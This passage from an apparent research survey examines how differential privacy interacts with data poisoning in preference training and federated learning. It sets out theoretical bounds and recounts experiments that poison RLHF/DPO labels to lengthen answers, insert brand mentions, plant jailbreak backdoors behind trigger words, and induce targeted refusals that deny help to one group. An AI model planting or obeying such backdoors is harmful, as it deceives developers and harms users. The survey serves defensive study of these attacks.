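The first term is what the fake accounts would gain by claiming to prefer the item and then adding noise honestly. The second is the extra gain from skipping the noise, and it grows as ε shrinks. With two items, f = 0.5 and β = 1%, the formula gives the same 1.1 and 10 points as the voting example. Cao and colleagues call the larger gain under stronger privacy a security–privacy trade-off, and they proved that it occurs in all three noise schemes they examined. It occurs because stronger privacy makes honest reports less informative but doesn't change the best false report.

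For preference labels, their comparison favours the simplest scheme, plain randomized response. At ε = 1, and with one item to promote, the attacker gains less under it than under the other two schemes when there are four options or fewer. The other two are safer when there are five or more.

Cao and colleagues tested their attacks on synthetic data, fire-department calls and census records, none of it preference data. On all three, fake accounts making up 5% of the total pushed ten randomly chosen items into the estimated top 15. Defences had mixed success. Against one scheme, the attack raised the estimated combined share of ten items by 158 percentage points, which was possible only because the estimates did not have to add up to 100%. Rescaling them so that they did cut the gain to 46 points, and searching for reports with unusual patterns cut it almost to zero. Against another scheme,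 both defences together still left a gain of 43 points. Pattern searches would not work on single yes/no labels, because they need long reports with some internal structure.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols*, Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied private estimates of how many people fall within a range, such as an age band or a map area. They found that a common rescaling step amplified well-designed attacks, and that one fake user could have five to ten times the influence of a normal one.

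An attacker may care more about an item's rank than its share, for example when trying to place a product above a competitor. Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation*, worked out how to allocate a limited number of fake accounts to change rankings. Overtaking an item takes few fake reports when the gap is small, but further reports for the target don't improve its rank unless there are enough to overtake the next rival. Fake reports can generally only raise an item's count, so an attacker who wants to push an item down must raise the items just below it. This makes the attack harder to plan, but also means the attacker never has to submit an implausibly large number of reports for one item. Zhan and colleagues report that recent defences that worked very well against attacks on shares were inadequate against attacks on ranks.

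Their rankings come from counts of items rather than comparisons between pairs of answers, but the effect of the noise multiplier also applies to a two-way vote. Suppose a million people vote and A trails B by 49% to 51%. An attacker needs to control about 19,600 voters to bring A level if those voters lie before the noise is added. If they instead submit their votes without adding noise, about 9,200 are enough at ε = 1 and about 1,000 at ε = 0.1. Cao and colleagues cite an older survey of the black market in which phone-verified Google accounts cost 3 to 50 cents each, so a thousand would have cost at most $500.

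### From votes to trained models

Most pairs of answers in preference training have few labels, often only one, so the collector cannot correct the share of votes for each pair as it could when counting votes. The correction has to go into the training itself. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) does this for both RLHF and DPO. It replaces the usual values, 1 for "A preferred" and 0 for "B preferred", with corrected ones, which at ε = 1 are 1.58 and −0.58. The training loss then has the same average as it would with the true labels.

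They compared two kinds of corruption. In corruption before noise, annotators submit false choices, which the devices randomize like any others. In corruption after noise, someone replaces already randomized labels, either by tampering with the device or by altering the stored records. They assume the attacker can inspect the whole dataset before choosing which labels to change, up to a share α of the total.

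Zhou and colleagues assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features, so that training amounts to estimating the weights. Leaving out constants, the error after training on n labels is at most

- √α + c(ε)√(d/n) for corruption before noise
- c(ε)√α + c(ε)√(d/n) for corruption after noise

The second term in each line is the error that privacy ordinarily adds, and it is the same in both. Noise multiplies the effect of false labels only when they are introduced after the noise is added. If the data satisfy a stricter condition called uniform coverage, explained below, √α improves to α in both bounds. When some attackers falsify labels before the noise is added and others tamper with them afterwards, their effects add up.

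How annotators can corrupt labels therefore depends on who adds the noise. If the trainer collects the true labels and adds the noise itself, annotators can only corrupt their labels before the noise is added. If each annotator's own device adds the noise, they can corrupt labels before or after that step, so this arrangement requires more trust in the annotators, although it requires less in the collector.

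In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2026) analysed an existing algorithm, SquareχPO, more carefully than before. They tightened the term for corruption before noise from √α to α, and the term for corruption after noise from √(c(ε)α) to c(ε)α. Their result does not require uniform coverage and is not limited to scores that are weighted sums. With 1% of labels corrupted and ε = 0.5, the first term falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and the second from 0.20 to 0.04.

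SquareχPO is a variant of DPO and works in three steps:

1. As in DPO, it uses the change in each answer's probability since preference training began to compute P, the model's implied chance that A beats B. Unlike DPO, it adds a stronger penalty for favouring answers that the original model would rarely have written.
2. It codes the reported label as z = 1 if A won and z = −1 if B won, and multiplies it by c(ε).
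3. It adjusts the model to make the sum of [2P − 1 − c(ε)z]² over all pairs as small as possible.

At ε = 1, the model's prediction 2P − 1 always lies between −1 and 1, while each target c(ε)z is either 2.16 or −2.16, so no prediction can match its target. An exact match is unnecessary because squared error is smallest, on average, when the prediction equals the average of the targets. Without corruption, that average equals the average of the true labels.

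If a share α of labels is corrupted before the noise is added, the average true label moves by at most 2α, because labels run from −1 to 1. The noise and the correction then cancel, so the average target is also off by at most 2α. If the corruption comes after the noise, the average *reported* label moves by at most 2α, and the multiplication in step 2 turns this into 2c(ε)α. That multiplication accounts for the whole difference between the two bounds.

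The formula in step 3 contains ε but neither α nor the order of noise and corruption, so a developer can run the same training without knowing how many labels are false or how they became false. The size of the remaining error still depends on both, and the developer may never find out which bound applied.

More data cannot remove this error. Additional labels bring the model closer to the average target, but that average is still wrong if 1% of the new labels are also corrupt. More data help only when they reduce α, for example when the number of honest annotators grows while the attacker's number of accounts stays fixed.

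Weng and colleagues argue that no algorithm can do better than α and c(ε)α, apart from factors that depend on coverage and the range of scores. Earlier work had proved the same limits for simpler problems, such as estimating an average and choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Learning from comparisons is at least as hard, because a comparison contains less information than a direct report of the payoff. The extra factor c(ε) therefore comes from letting annotators add their own noise, and a better algorithm could not remove it.

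They also extended the result to training that continues while users give feedback. In each round, a user writes a prompt, receives two answers and returns a randomized label, and the developer then updates the model. The corruption terms are again α and c(ε)α, even if the attacker adapts to earlier rounds.

The squared loss matters for the proof because it has an upper limit when predictions are bounded, so a small share of false labels can do only limited damage. Standard DPO uses a logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit and can heavily penalize a very confident model for a single label that contradicts it. Weng and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic loss can have a similar guarantee for general models. Zhou and colleagues proved one for a corrected logarithmic loss, but only in their simpler setting, where the size of the weights is limited.

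Switching to a squared loss doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Weng and colleagues trained GPT2-large, a small language model from 2019, on 1,442 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences, with noise at ε = 0.5 and no corruption. The models trained with the squared loss and with two logarithmic losses each won between 61% and 62% of comparisons against the model before preference training. This result supports using the squared loss under noise, but the experiment did not test whether that loss resists poisoning.

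### A small test of the order

Zhou and colleagues did test corruption, also on GPT2-large. They had GPT-4o write 1,697 financial scenarios, each with a cautious answer and a risky one, and labelled the cautious answer as preferred. They corrupted 10% of the labels, either before or after adding the noise. They first trained the model to imitate the cautious answers, then trained it on the preference labels with a version of DPO that corrects for the noise. Another language model compared the results with those of the model trained only by imitation. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the win rate over five runs.

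| ε | Corruption before noise | Corruption after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

Corruption after noise did more damage at both settings. At ε = 1, however, the spreads overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. At ε = 0.5 the spreads come close but don't overlap, and the result without corruption also supports the finding. With noise at ε = 0.5 and no corruption, the same method won 65.8% of comparisons. Corruption before the noise lowered that by about one percentage point, and corruption after it by about seven.

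The simulation also produces more wrong labels when corruption comes after the noise, because noise added after corruption sometimes flips a false label back to the truth. At ε = 1, 34.2% of labels are wrong when corruption comes last, and 31.5% when it comes first. At ε = 0.5, the figures are 44.0% and 40.2%. The comparison is still fair because the theory describes this same mechanism, but the test cannot show much more than that a model learns less from data with more wrong labels.

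A sharper test is whether the damage grows in proportion to c(ε). In this simulation, 10% corruption before the noise should leave 80% of the average pull toward the cautious answer at either ε, once the training has corrected for the noise. With corruption after the noise, 68% should remain at ε = 1 and 49% at ε = 0.5. The observed difference in win rates grew from 4.2 to 5.8 points, but that increase is well within the variation between runs. By the same calculation, corruption after the noise would reverse the preference at ε = 0.1. Zhou and colleagues did not run corruption at ε = 0.1, though it would have been the clearest test.

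### What the bounds assume

All the bounds depend on coverage, meaning how well the collected comparisons represent the answers that matter. Zhou and colleagues' stricter condition, uniform coverage, requires the pairs to differ along every feature that affects the score. If no pair differs in how cautious the answers are, for example, the labels contain no information about the value of caution. When only a few pairs differ in this way, a few false labels on them could decide that value. Weng and colleagues' weaker condition requires the original model to be reasonably likely to write the answers that the target model would write, and the bound gets worse as those answers become rarer.

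The proofs also assume that honest choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores for everyone. Real annotators differ in their values, and a group with unusual tastes would appear in the theory either as part of α or as random variation. The bounds therefore describe how far a model may be from the scores of an idealized common annotator.

The bounds can also be very large. Weng and colleagues' result includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of possible scores. With R = 3 the factor is about 400, so even 1% corruption gives a figure larger than the whole range. The bounds are useful for comparing arrangements and seeing how error grows with α and ε, but a developer cannot use them to predict how much damage a given number of attackers would do to a particular model.

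Both sets of bounds assume that attackers can corrupt labels but not prompts or answers. This assumption suits hired annotators, but a chat user who writes the prompt can also choose the text that accompanies a false label. Zhou and colleagues compare their result with earlier work that let attackers corrupt the prompts and answers as well as the labels, where the error grew as α to the power of one quarter. At 1% corruption, α to the power of one quarter is 0.32, while √α is 0.10.

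Weng and colleagues get their better bounds by assuming a weaker attacker. In their model, known as Huber corruption, each label independently has a probability α of coming from a bad source, whereas Zhou and colleagues' attacker can choose to corrupt the labels that will do the most harm. This matters for backdoors because someone planting one would put all the false labels on prompts that contain the trigger. If 1% of all labels are false and they include every label on those prompts, the relevant α for those prompts is 100%.

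Even a bound that allows for an attacker who chooses which labels to poison may not rule out a backdoor, because it limits the average loss over ordinary prompts. Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt out of 10,000 and the model gives the worst possible answer whenever it appears. The average score then falls by at most one ten-thousandth of its range, which is far smaller than any drop these bounds could rule out.

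## Theory: when privacy and robustness conflict in distributed training

Besides submitting false labels, a malicious participant in federated learning can send the server any model update in every round and adapt it to the current model. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) worked out the smallest error that any method can guarantee in this setting. They found that privacy and robustness each reduce accuracy, and that combining them adds a further loss. When a trusted collector sees the raw data, however, other theorists have proved that privacy itself limits poisoning.

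These results concern statistical estimation and general model training, not preference data, so applying them to preference labels is an extrapolation.

### Three costs in one bound

Suppose n participants hold m records each. Up to f of them are malicious, and the server does not know which. No method can guarantee a good model if half or more are malicious, so f must be below n/2. The server follows the protocol but tries to learn the records, so each honest participant must make everything it sends (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to each of its records. The error is the amount by which the trained model's average loss on honest participants' records exceeds the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, no method for a model with d parameters can guarantee an error below

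d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

The term d/(ε²nm²) is the error that privacy alone adds. It grows with the number of parameters, because each one needs noise, and shrinks as more participants join, because their noise averages out.

The term (f/n)·G² is the error due to robustness alone, where G measures how much honest participants' data differ. The server can't distinguish a malicious participant from an honest one with unusual data, even with more records per person. In preference training, sincere differences in taste would raise G.

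The middle term, (f/n)·1/(ε²m²), is the additional error from requiring both privacy and robustness. A robust server ignores contributions that are far from the rest. Privacy noise spreads out the honest contributions, so a malicious one can be further from the true value without standing out. Recruiting more participants does not reduce this term if the malicious share stays the same, but collecting more records from each participant does. If each participant provides 50 labels instead of five, hiding any one label takes far less noise, and the term is 100 times smaller. This advantage disappears under user-level privacy, where all 50 labels count as a single record.

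The ratio of the middle term to the privacy term is f/d, so the middle term is relatively small whenever the model has many more parameters than there are malicious participants. With ten malicious participants, the middle term is 0.25% of the privacy term for a reward model that trains one layer of 4,000 weights, but ten times the privacy term for a simple vote, where d = 1. The privacy term itself grows with d, so a small ratio does not mean that a large model is safe or accurate.

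### Where the additional cost comes from

The proof relies on the server not knowing which participants are malicious. It uses any private and robust method to estimate the average of one participant's m private numbers, all between −1 and +1. Of the other participants, f have datasets filled with −1 and the remaining n − f − 1 have datasets filled with +1. Because the private average lies between these extremes, the method's output is always at least as close to that average as to f or more of the other datasets.

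The server cannot dismiss all of these datasets as malicious, because there are at least f + 1 of them, counting the private one. The error on the private average can therefore be at most about n/f times the overall error. Any private estimate from m records has a squared error of at least about 1/(ε²m²), by an existing theorem, so the overall error must be at least f/n times that.

The privacy term has a different proof, in which all n participants hold copies of the same dataset. With 1,000 participants and 50 records each, this proof requires ε below about 0.003. Allouah and colleagues note that another technique removes this restriction but gives a slightly weaker bound. The proof of the additional error term allows any ε below 1.

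### A method that reaches the bound

A lower bound might be too optimistic about what is possible, so Allouah and colleagues also built a training method, SAFE-DSHB, to match it. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends out the current model.
2. Each honest participant computes a capped, noisy gradient on a random batch of its records, as in DP-SGD.
3. The participant sends a running average of its noisy gradients from this and earlier rounds.
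4. The server considers every possible group of n − f participants. For each group, it finds the direction in which the contributions vary most. It then picks the group with the smallest such variation and updates the model with that group's average.

Every round uses some of the privacy budget, so training for more rounds requires more noise in each. The running average matters because it cancels much of this noise.

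SMEA, the aggregation rule in step 4, keeps the additional error from growing with the number of parameters. When a participant adds independent noise to d parameters, the total variance is d times the variance in any one direction. Guarantees for common robust rules, such as taking the median of each parameter, depend on the total variance, while SMEA's guarantee depends only on the variance in the direction where it is largest. With the median, the guaranteed limit on the additional error would be about f times the error due to privacy, instead of f/d times.

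SMEA is far too slow when there are many participants. With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, the server would have to examine about 17 trillion groups. The match with the lower bound also holds only for losses with a single, well-defined minimum. A reward model with one trained layer and a penalty on large weights can meet that condition, but training a whole language model does not. In that case, Allouah and colleagues prove only that training approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat.

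### Why an earlier result looked worse

In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) concluded that combining the two protections was impractical for large models. "Byzantine" participants are those who may behave arbitrarily. The analysis started from a standard condition for robust aggregation, which requires that the spread of honest gradients divided by the length of the true gradient stay below a constant. That constant depends on the aggregation rule and the share of malicious participants.

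Privacy noise adds about √d/(εb) to the spread, where d is the number of model parameters, ε is the privacy budget, and b is the number of records in a participant's batch. As d increases, the condition holds only if the batch grows in proportion to √d or the malicious share shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 25.6 million parameters, the calculated batch size is more than 5,000 records. The same scaling gives about 45,000 labels per participant for a reward model with 2 billion parameters. The annotators in Zhang and colleagues' private training experiment had 50 labels each.

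Guerraoui and colleagues also ran a small test in which they trained a 69-parameter model to recognise phishing websites with 11 participants, five of them malicious. With batches of 50, privacy noise or attacks alone did little harm to the model, but together they made it noticeably worse. Batches of 500 solved the problem. They therefore described the conflict as a practical antagonism rather than a strict impossibility.

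The conclusion changed because the condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a method that fails it may still train well. In 2023, Guerraoui, Gupta, Pinot and Stephan, who had co-written the 2021 paper, worked with Allouah on an analysis that measures the error directly instead of using the condition. The number of parameters still appears in the new bound, but mostly in the error that privacy would add even without an attacker.

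The conflict also arises without a central server. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) studies networks in which participants send noisy models directly to their neighbours, and each participant combines the models it receives using a robust rule. The result may differ from a weighted average of the honest models by up to some multiple of the distance between that average and the furthest honest model. Noise pushes the honest models apart, so it also increases the error introduced by the robust rule. This increase is smaller for rules with a smaller multiple.

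### How privacy limits poisoning under a trusted collector

When a trusted collector adds the noise, differential privacy itself limits what an attacker can achieve, even if the collector has no other defence.

Let D₀ be the clean dataset and Dₖ the same dataset after an attacker has changed k records. Change the records one at a time, which gives a chain D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ in which neighbours differ in one record. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), each step can multiply the probability of any set of outcomes E by at most e^ε. After k steps,

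P(M(Dₖ) ∈ E) ≤ e^(kε) · P(M(D₀) ∈ E)

Under the group-privacy bound, ten poisoned records with ε = 0.1 can multiply an outcome's probability by at most e¹, or about 2.7. An outcome with a 1% chance on clean data therefore has at most a 2.7% chance after the attack. With ε = 1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the bound no longer limits the probability of an outcome that started at 1%.

Unlike the limits on average loss, this bound covers every outcome, including a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose a backdoor would arise from clean data with a probability of one in a million. To raise that probability to one half, an attacker would need at least 132 records at ε = 0.1, but might need only 14 at ε = 1.

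Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proposed using this property as a defence. Their attacker knows the whole dataset and the training method, but not the random noise. If a non-negative score measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal, the attacker must change at least (1/ε)·ln τ records to reduce the expected score by a factor τ. A hundredfold reduction requires changing at least 47 records at ε = 0.1 and at least five at ε = 1. Their attacks did less damage than the bound permits, so the real protection may be stronger than the guarantee.

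Most private training of neural networks allows a small δ, which weakens the bound. Each step in the chain adds δ, and later steps magnify it, for a total of δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With δ = 0.00001 and ten poisoned records, this total is less than 0.02 percentage points at ε = 0.1 but about 13 points at ε = 1.

### From robust methods to private ones

Robustness can also help privacy. *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) showed with several examples that robust estimators make good starting points for private ones. One extreme value can move an average by any amount, so hiding that value takes a lot of noise. The median, one of the paper's examples, usually moves very little when one value changes, so a little noise can be enough. Since the median is not stable on every dataset, their method first checks privately that the data are well behaved and releases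 an answer only if they are.

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, gave a general recipe for turning a robust estimator into a private one. For each possible answer t, count the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the robust estimator return t. Then choose an answer at random, with probability proportional to

e^(−ε · count/2)

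At ε = 1, an answer that requires ten changed records has less than 1% of the weight of one that requires none. The choice is private because altering one record changes each answer's count by at most one. It is also accurate, since any answer that a robust estimator could produce after a few changes is close to the truth.

They also proved that for problems with few parameters, the lowest possible error under ε-differential privacy is about the same as the lowest possible error when an attacker corrupts roughly 1/ε records, up to a logarithmic factor. At ε = 0.1, that means tens of records, whether the dataset has a thousand or a million. The equivalence weakens as the number of parameters grows, and the recipe may take too long to run in practice.

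Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues independently found the same method in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) and made it efficient for some problems, including estimating the mean and covariance of a normal distribution in many dimensions. Their private estimators also tolerate corruption of a fixed fraction of the data. They caution that the best robust estimator does not always lead to the best private one.

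A private method can tolerate a fixed fraction of false records without any added defence, but only if it almost never fails on clean data. Georgiev and Hopkins proved this in *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) by applying the group-privacy bound to the probability of a bad result. If 100 of 10,000 records are false and ε = 1, that probability can grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³. The method must therefore fail less than once in 10⁴⁵ runs on clean data to keep its failure rate below 3% under attack. Running a method repeatedly and combining the answers usually makes failure rarer, but each repetition uses more of the privacy budget. Some optimal estimators for simple statistics reach such failure rates, but no comparable guarantee exists for the usual ways of training a language model on preferences.

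### Who may see the raw labels

The two groups of results are compatible because they differ in who can see the raw data. A trusted collector can look for outliers before adding noise. A server that is not allowed to see raw data has to look for them among noisy contributions, and malicious participants can skip the noise. The group-privacy bound still applies to someone who submits false data but lets the device add noise honestly, but not to someone who replaces the device's message. The noise multiplier increases the damage in the second case.

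A company that employs annotators and stores their raw labels can compare annotators, remove suspicious labels and train with central noise. Its published privacy guarantee holds only if the privacy analysis includes the removal step, as it does for Zhang and colleagues' outlier rule. The group-privacy bound also applies, but it is weak at the budgets used in practice. Zhang and colleagues' budget of ε = 8 per person, for example, would allow a single malicious annotator to multiply the probability of an outcome by nearly 3,000. The bound also covers only what the privacy guarantee covers, so a method that protects only labels does not limit an attacker who also writes the prompts.

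A second company leaves the labels on users' devices and receives only noisy updates. Allouah and colleagues' lower bound applies here, so no aggregation rule can avoid the additional error. For a large reward model, this error is likely to matter less than the noise that privacy already requires, especially if each user has few labels. For a decision closer to a vote, such as choosing between two policies for a model's behaviour, the part of the error due to attackers can be the largest.

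### Partial trust among participants

A company may be able to avoid both extremes if participants trust one another a little. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) assumes that each pair of participants shares a secret random seed unknown to the server. As in secure aggregation, one member of each pair adds noise generated from the seed and the other subtracts it. Each participant also adds a little independent noise.

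The server receives individual updates, each with about as much noise as under local privacy. Noise shared by two honest participants cancels in the average. Noise shared by an honest participant and a malicious one may remain, because the malicious one can send anything and the server may discard its update. The error therefore grows with f. The table gives the error when the privacy guarantee protects a participant's whole dataset and the model has more parameters than there are participants. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the error caused by real differences between participants.

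| Trust assumption | Error | Relative error with n = 1,000 and f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | d/(n²ε²) | 1 |
| Untrusted server, shared seeds | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 11 |
| Untrusted server, no shared seeds | d/(nε²) | 1,000 |

The result in the middle row holds even if every malicious participant gives its seeds to the server, because the seeds shared between honest participants stay secret. If malicious participants remain 10% of the group as it grows, the error is about a tenth of the error without seeds.

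The method, CafCor, also replaces SMEA with a faster rule. The server repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and lowers the weight of the updates that contribute most to that variation. This takes at most 2f rounds, whereas SMEA searches through every group.

In tests on two sets of small images, with 100 participants, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% and 72% accuracy, the same as ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers. When the malicious participants shared their seeds with the server, accuracy on the first set fell by 8 points. Ordinary training under local privacy reached roughly 30% at best. However, the privacy budgets (ε) were between 26 and 40, and even ε = 26.4 permits a likelihood ratio of about 290 billion. The experiments therefore show that the noise cancels as intended, but not that the method works under a meaningful privacy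 guarantee.

Shared seeds would suit a few dozen data-labelling firms better than a public voting site. A thousand participants form almost half a million pairs, and every pair must exchange seeds before training begins. The server also needs an upper limit on f, which is hard to set when one person can open many accounts. Allouah and colleagues leave open the smallest possible error under this kind of trust and whether CafCor achieves it.

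## Experiments on poisoned preferences and on noise as cover

Theorems bound the effect of poisoning in idealized settings, but they do not predict how many false labels it takes to change a real language model. Researchers have measured this by corrupting part of a preference dataset, training a model on it and comparing it with a model trained on clean data. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The experiments did not add privacy noise. Apart from the small GPT2-large test, the evidence on noise and poisoning together therefore comes from federated learning, mostly with image classifiers.

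### How few bad labels are enough

An attacker who can only choose between two answers can still change a model's behaviour. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reversed 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset of about 330,000 answer pairs to favour longer answers, which cost users more when a provider charges by the token (a word or part of a word). After RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts. The figure was 57% when the attacker picked suitable labels at random instead of choosing the most useful ones.

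Little else about the model changed. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily mistake the drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

An attacker who can also write answers has more freedom. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company, group or organization positively or negatively. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs (4.6%) to the 44,000 pairs in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and 3,500 (1%) to a larger dataset built from votes on Reddit answers. They also put poisoned answers among the examples that the model imitated before preference training.

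Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six names, two sentiments and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions became more common over three rounds of training and appeared in answers to at least 10% of test prompts. Eighteen succeeded. Ten of the twelve positive attacks put the name into at least 95% of answers, while negative mentions were harder to produce. The strongest attacks would be easy to notice, because users would see the model praise an oil company, for example, in almost every answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a real attacker would want the mentions only in answers to certain prompts.

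Poisoned preference data can plant a backdoor in a model. Rando and Tramèr (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, added a trigger word to some prompts and labeled harmful answers as preferred. After RLHF, the model was more likely to ignore its safety training when the trigger was present. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, found that such backdoors required poisoning at least 4% of the data under RLHF but as little as 0.5% under DPO. One likely reason is that DPO trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. In a dataset of 44,000 pairs, 0.5% is 220 labels, which a single annotator could supply.

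The same share of poisoned data can do very different amounts of damage, depending on the model and the content the attacker promotes. For *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of the HH-RLHF preference dataset and trained 21 models on it, mainly with DPO. They measured how much more often each model mentioned a chosen name when the trigger was present. Averaged over four names, the increase was 82 percentage points for one 14-billion-parameter model and less than one point for a 9-billion-parameter model from another developer. Within the Llama 2 family, it was 67 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 13-billion one. The results also varied by name. For the 7-billion model, the increase was 96 points for "Trump" and 4 for "Tesla".

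Without the trigger, nearly all the poisoned models mentioned the names about as often as clean models did, so ordinary testing would show little. Fu and colleagues also found that some backdoors responded to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. They take this as a sign that backdoors are hard to detect, but it might also help testers, who would not need to find the exact trigger.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user who could only write prompts and rate answers could change a model for everyone. After preference training on such ratings, the model was more likely to repeat invented facts, write insecure code and produce fake financial news, even in conversations with no malicious prompt. The result supports the concern that protecting labels is not enough when users also control the text.

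Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group. They poisoned examples for the model to imitate rather than preference labels, so the experiment concerns alignment training more broadly. With 2% of the examples poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model refused 68% of questions on the targeted topics. When the attack covered only one political party's healthcare policy, poisoning 0.2% of the examples produced a 73% refusal rate. A medical chatbot built on a model trained with 1% poisoned data refused 23% of questions from patients of one ethnicity but rarely refused the same questions from other patients.

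### What filters found in the data

A common way to filter out poisoned records is to remove those with the highest training loss. This assumes that false labels are hard to fit because they contradict what the model learns from the rest of the data. Against the length attack, Wang, Wu and colleagues removed the 5% of examples with the highest loss and retrained the model. The share of prompts with longer answers fell only from 73% to 65%, while harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.

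The filter did poorly partly because the attack targeted close calls, where reversing a label adds little loss. Honest labels can also have a high loss. Even the clean reward model mispredicted about 30% of the test labels, so mispredicted honest labels probably far outnumbered the 5% of labels that were false.

The same approach did no better against poisoned refusals. Al Mamun and colleagues removed the half of the training data with the highest loss, which eliminated 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would. They suggest that a model with safety training can already refuse, so it learns new refusals easily and their loss stays low. They also tested a detector of unusual activity inside the model, which scored at least 98% on ordinary backdoors but at most 13% on the poisoned refusals.

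Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that their poisoned answers would be hard to filter out because they closely resemble the originals in wording and meaning. They inferred this from measures of similarity and did not test a filter. All 2,000 pairs they added to HH-RLHF included an answer containing the same name, so counting names might have revealed the attack, even with noisy or unlinked labels.

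They recommend a more promising defence, which is to use separate sources for the reward model's training data and for the examples that the language model imitates. They recommend it because a reward model trained on clean data, when choosing among the poisoned language model's answers, seldom picked those with the target name until most of the candidates contained it. This defence requires no information about individual annotators, so it is compatible with all three privacy protections. It fails if an attacker contributes to both sources, and unlinked data would make that harder to rule out.

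### The experiments have no separate annotators

In the attacks on fixed preference datasets, the attacker changes or adds records without belonging to any identifiable group of annotators. Wang, Wu and colleagues let the attacker search the whole dataset for the most useful labels to reverse, whereas real annotators see only the pairs the collector assigns them.

The 73% result is closer to a worst case for 5% false labels than to what a group of dishonest workers would achieve. As a rough calculation, suppose that 3,300 annotators supplied the 330,000 labels, 100 each, and that every attacker reversed 30 of their own, as in the invented example of one bad annotator among fifty. Reversing 5% of the labels, or 16,500, would then take 550 attackers, a sixth of all annotators. If the collector assigned pairs at random, these attackers would receive only about a sixth of the pairs that the attack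 would have chosen.

The missing identities could also make detection look harder than it is. In the invented example, 30 reversed labels put an annotator's disagreement count 3.5 standard deviations above the honest average, but a filter without identities can't use this. That example assumed random reversals, however. If an attacker reverses only close calls, the count rises less because honest annotators already disagree about them, and it doesn't rise at all for pairs that split honest opinion evenly. A collector who can link each annotator's labels could still look for a slant, such as one person almost always choosing the longer of two otherwise similar answers.

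One annotator could plant a DPO backdoor that needs only 220 labels if the collector accepted that many from one account, while a limit of 100 labels per account would force the attacker to use at least three accounts. The user-feedback attack models a real contributor more closely, but testing detection would also require the rating histories of many honest users.

The experiments therefore don't test how well reliability scores, known-answer questions or comparisons between accounts would work against these attacks, or how much noise or unlinking would weaken those checks. Researchers could start with MultiPref, simulate attacks by some of its identified annotators, apply randomized response, and count how many attackers and honest annotators each check would remove.

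### Noise as a defence, and as cover

Early experiments suggested that privacy noise would help against backdoors. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun et al., 2019) found that noise too weak to give much privacy could suppress backdoors with little loss of accuracy. Naseri and colleagues reported in 2022 that differential privacy made federated models more resistant to backdoors while keeping them useful. In 2023, Xie and colleagues proved guarantees against backdoors in differentially private federated learning. The group-privacy bound is one reason to expect such results, as long as the noise applies to the attackers too.

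Servers often also filter out suspicious updates, and noise can interfere with the filter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. In each round, 30 of 120 clients took part, six of them malicious. The attackers put a white square on half of each malicious client's images so that the model would learn to classify any image with the square as one chosen digit. Honest clients trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1, which protected individual images rather than a client's whole dataset.

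The experiment compared malicious clients that added the required noise with malicious clients that skipped it, and tested both against six filters. It measured each filter's retention rate, the share of updates the filter let through. A filter that detects attackers should keep few malicious updates and most honest ones.

In the main comparison, every client had a similar mix of digits. Without a filter, the backdoor's success rate was close to 100% when malicious clients skipped the noise and considerably lower when they added it. When they added it, the filters removed honest and malicious updates almost indiscriminately and reduced the backdoor's success little further.

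The table gives results at ε = 1 from a related test in which each client had a favoured digit. Each retention column lists malicious updates first and honest ones second. Success is how often the model classified test images with the square as the attackers' digit. Because there are ten digits, success near 10% suggests that the backdoor failed.

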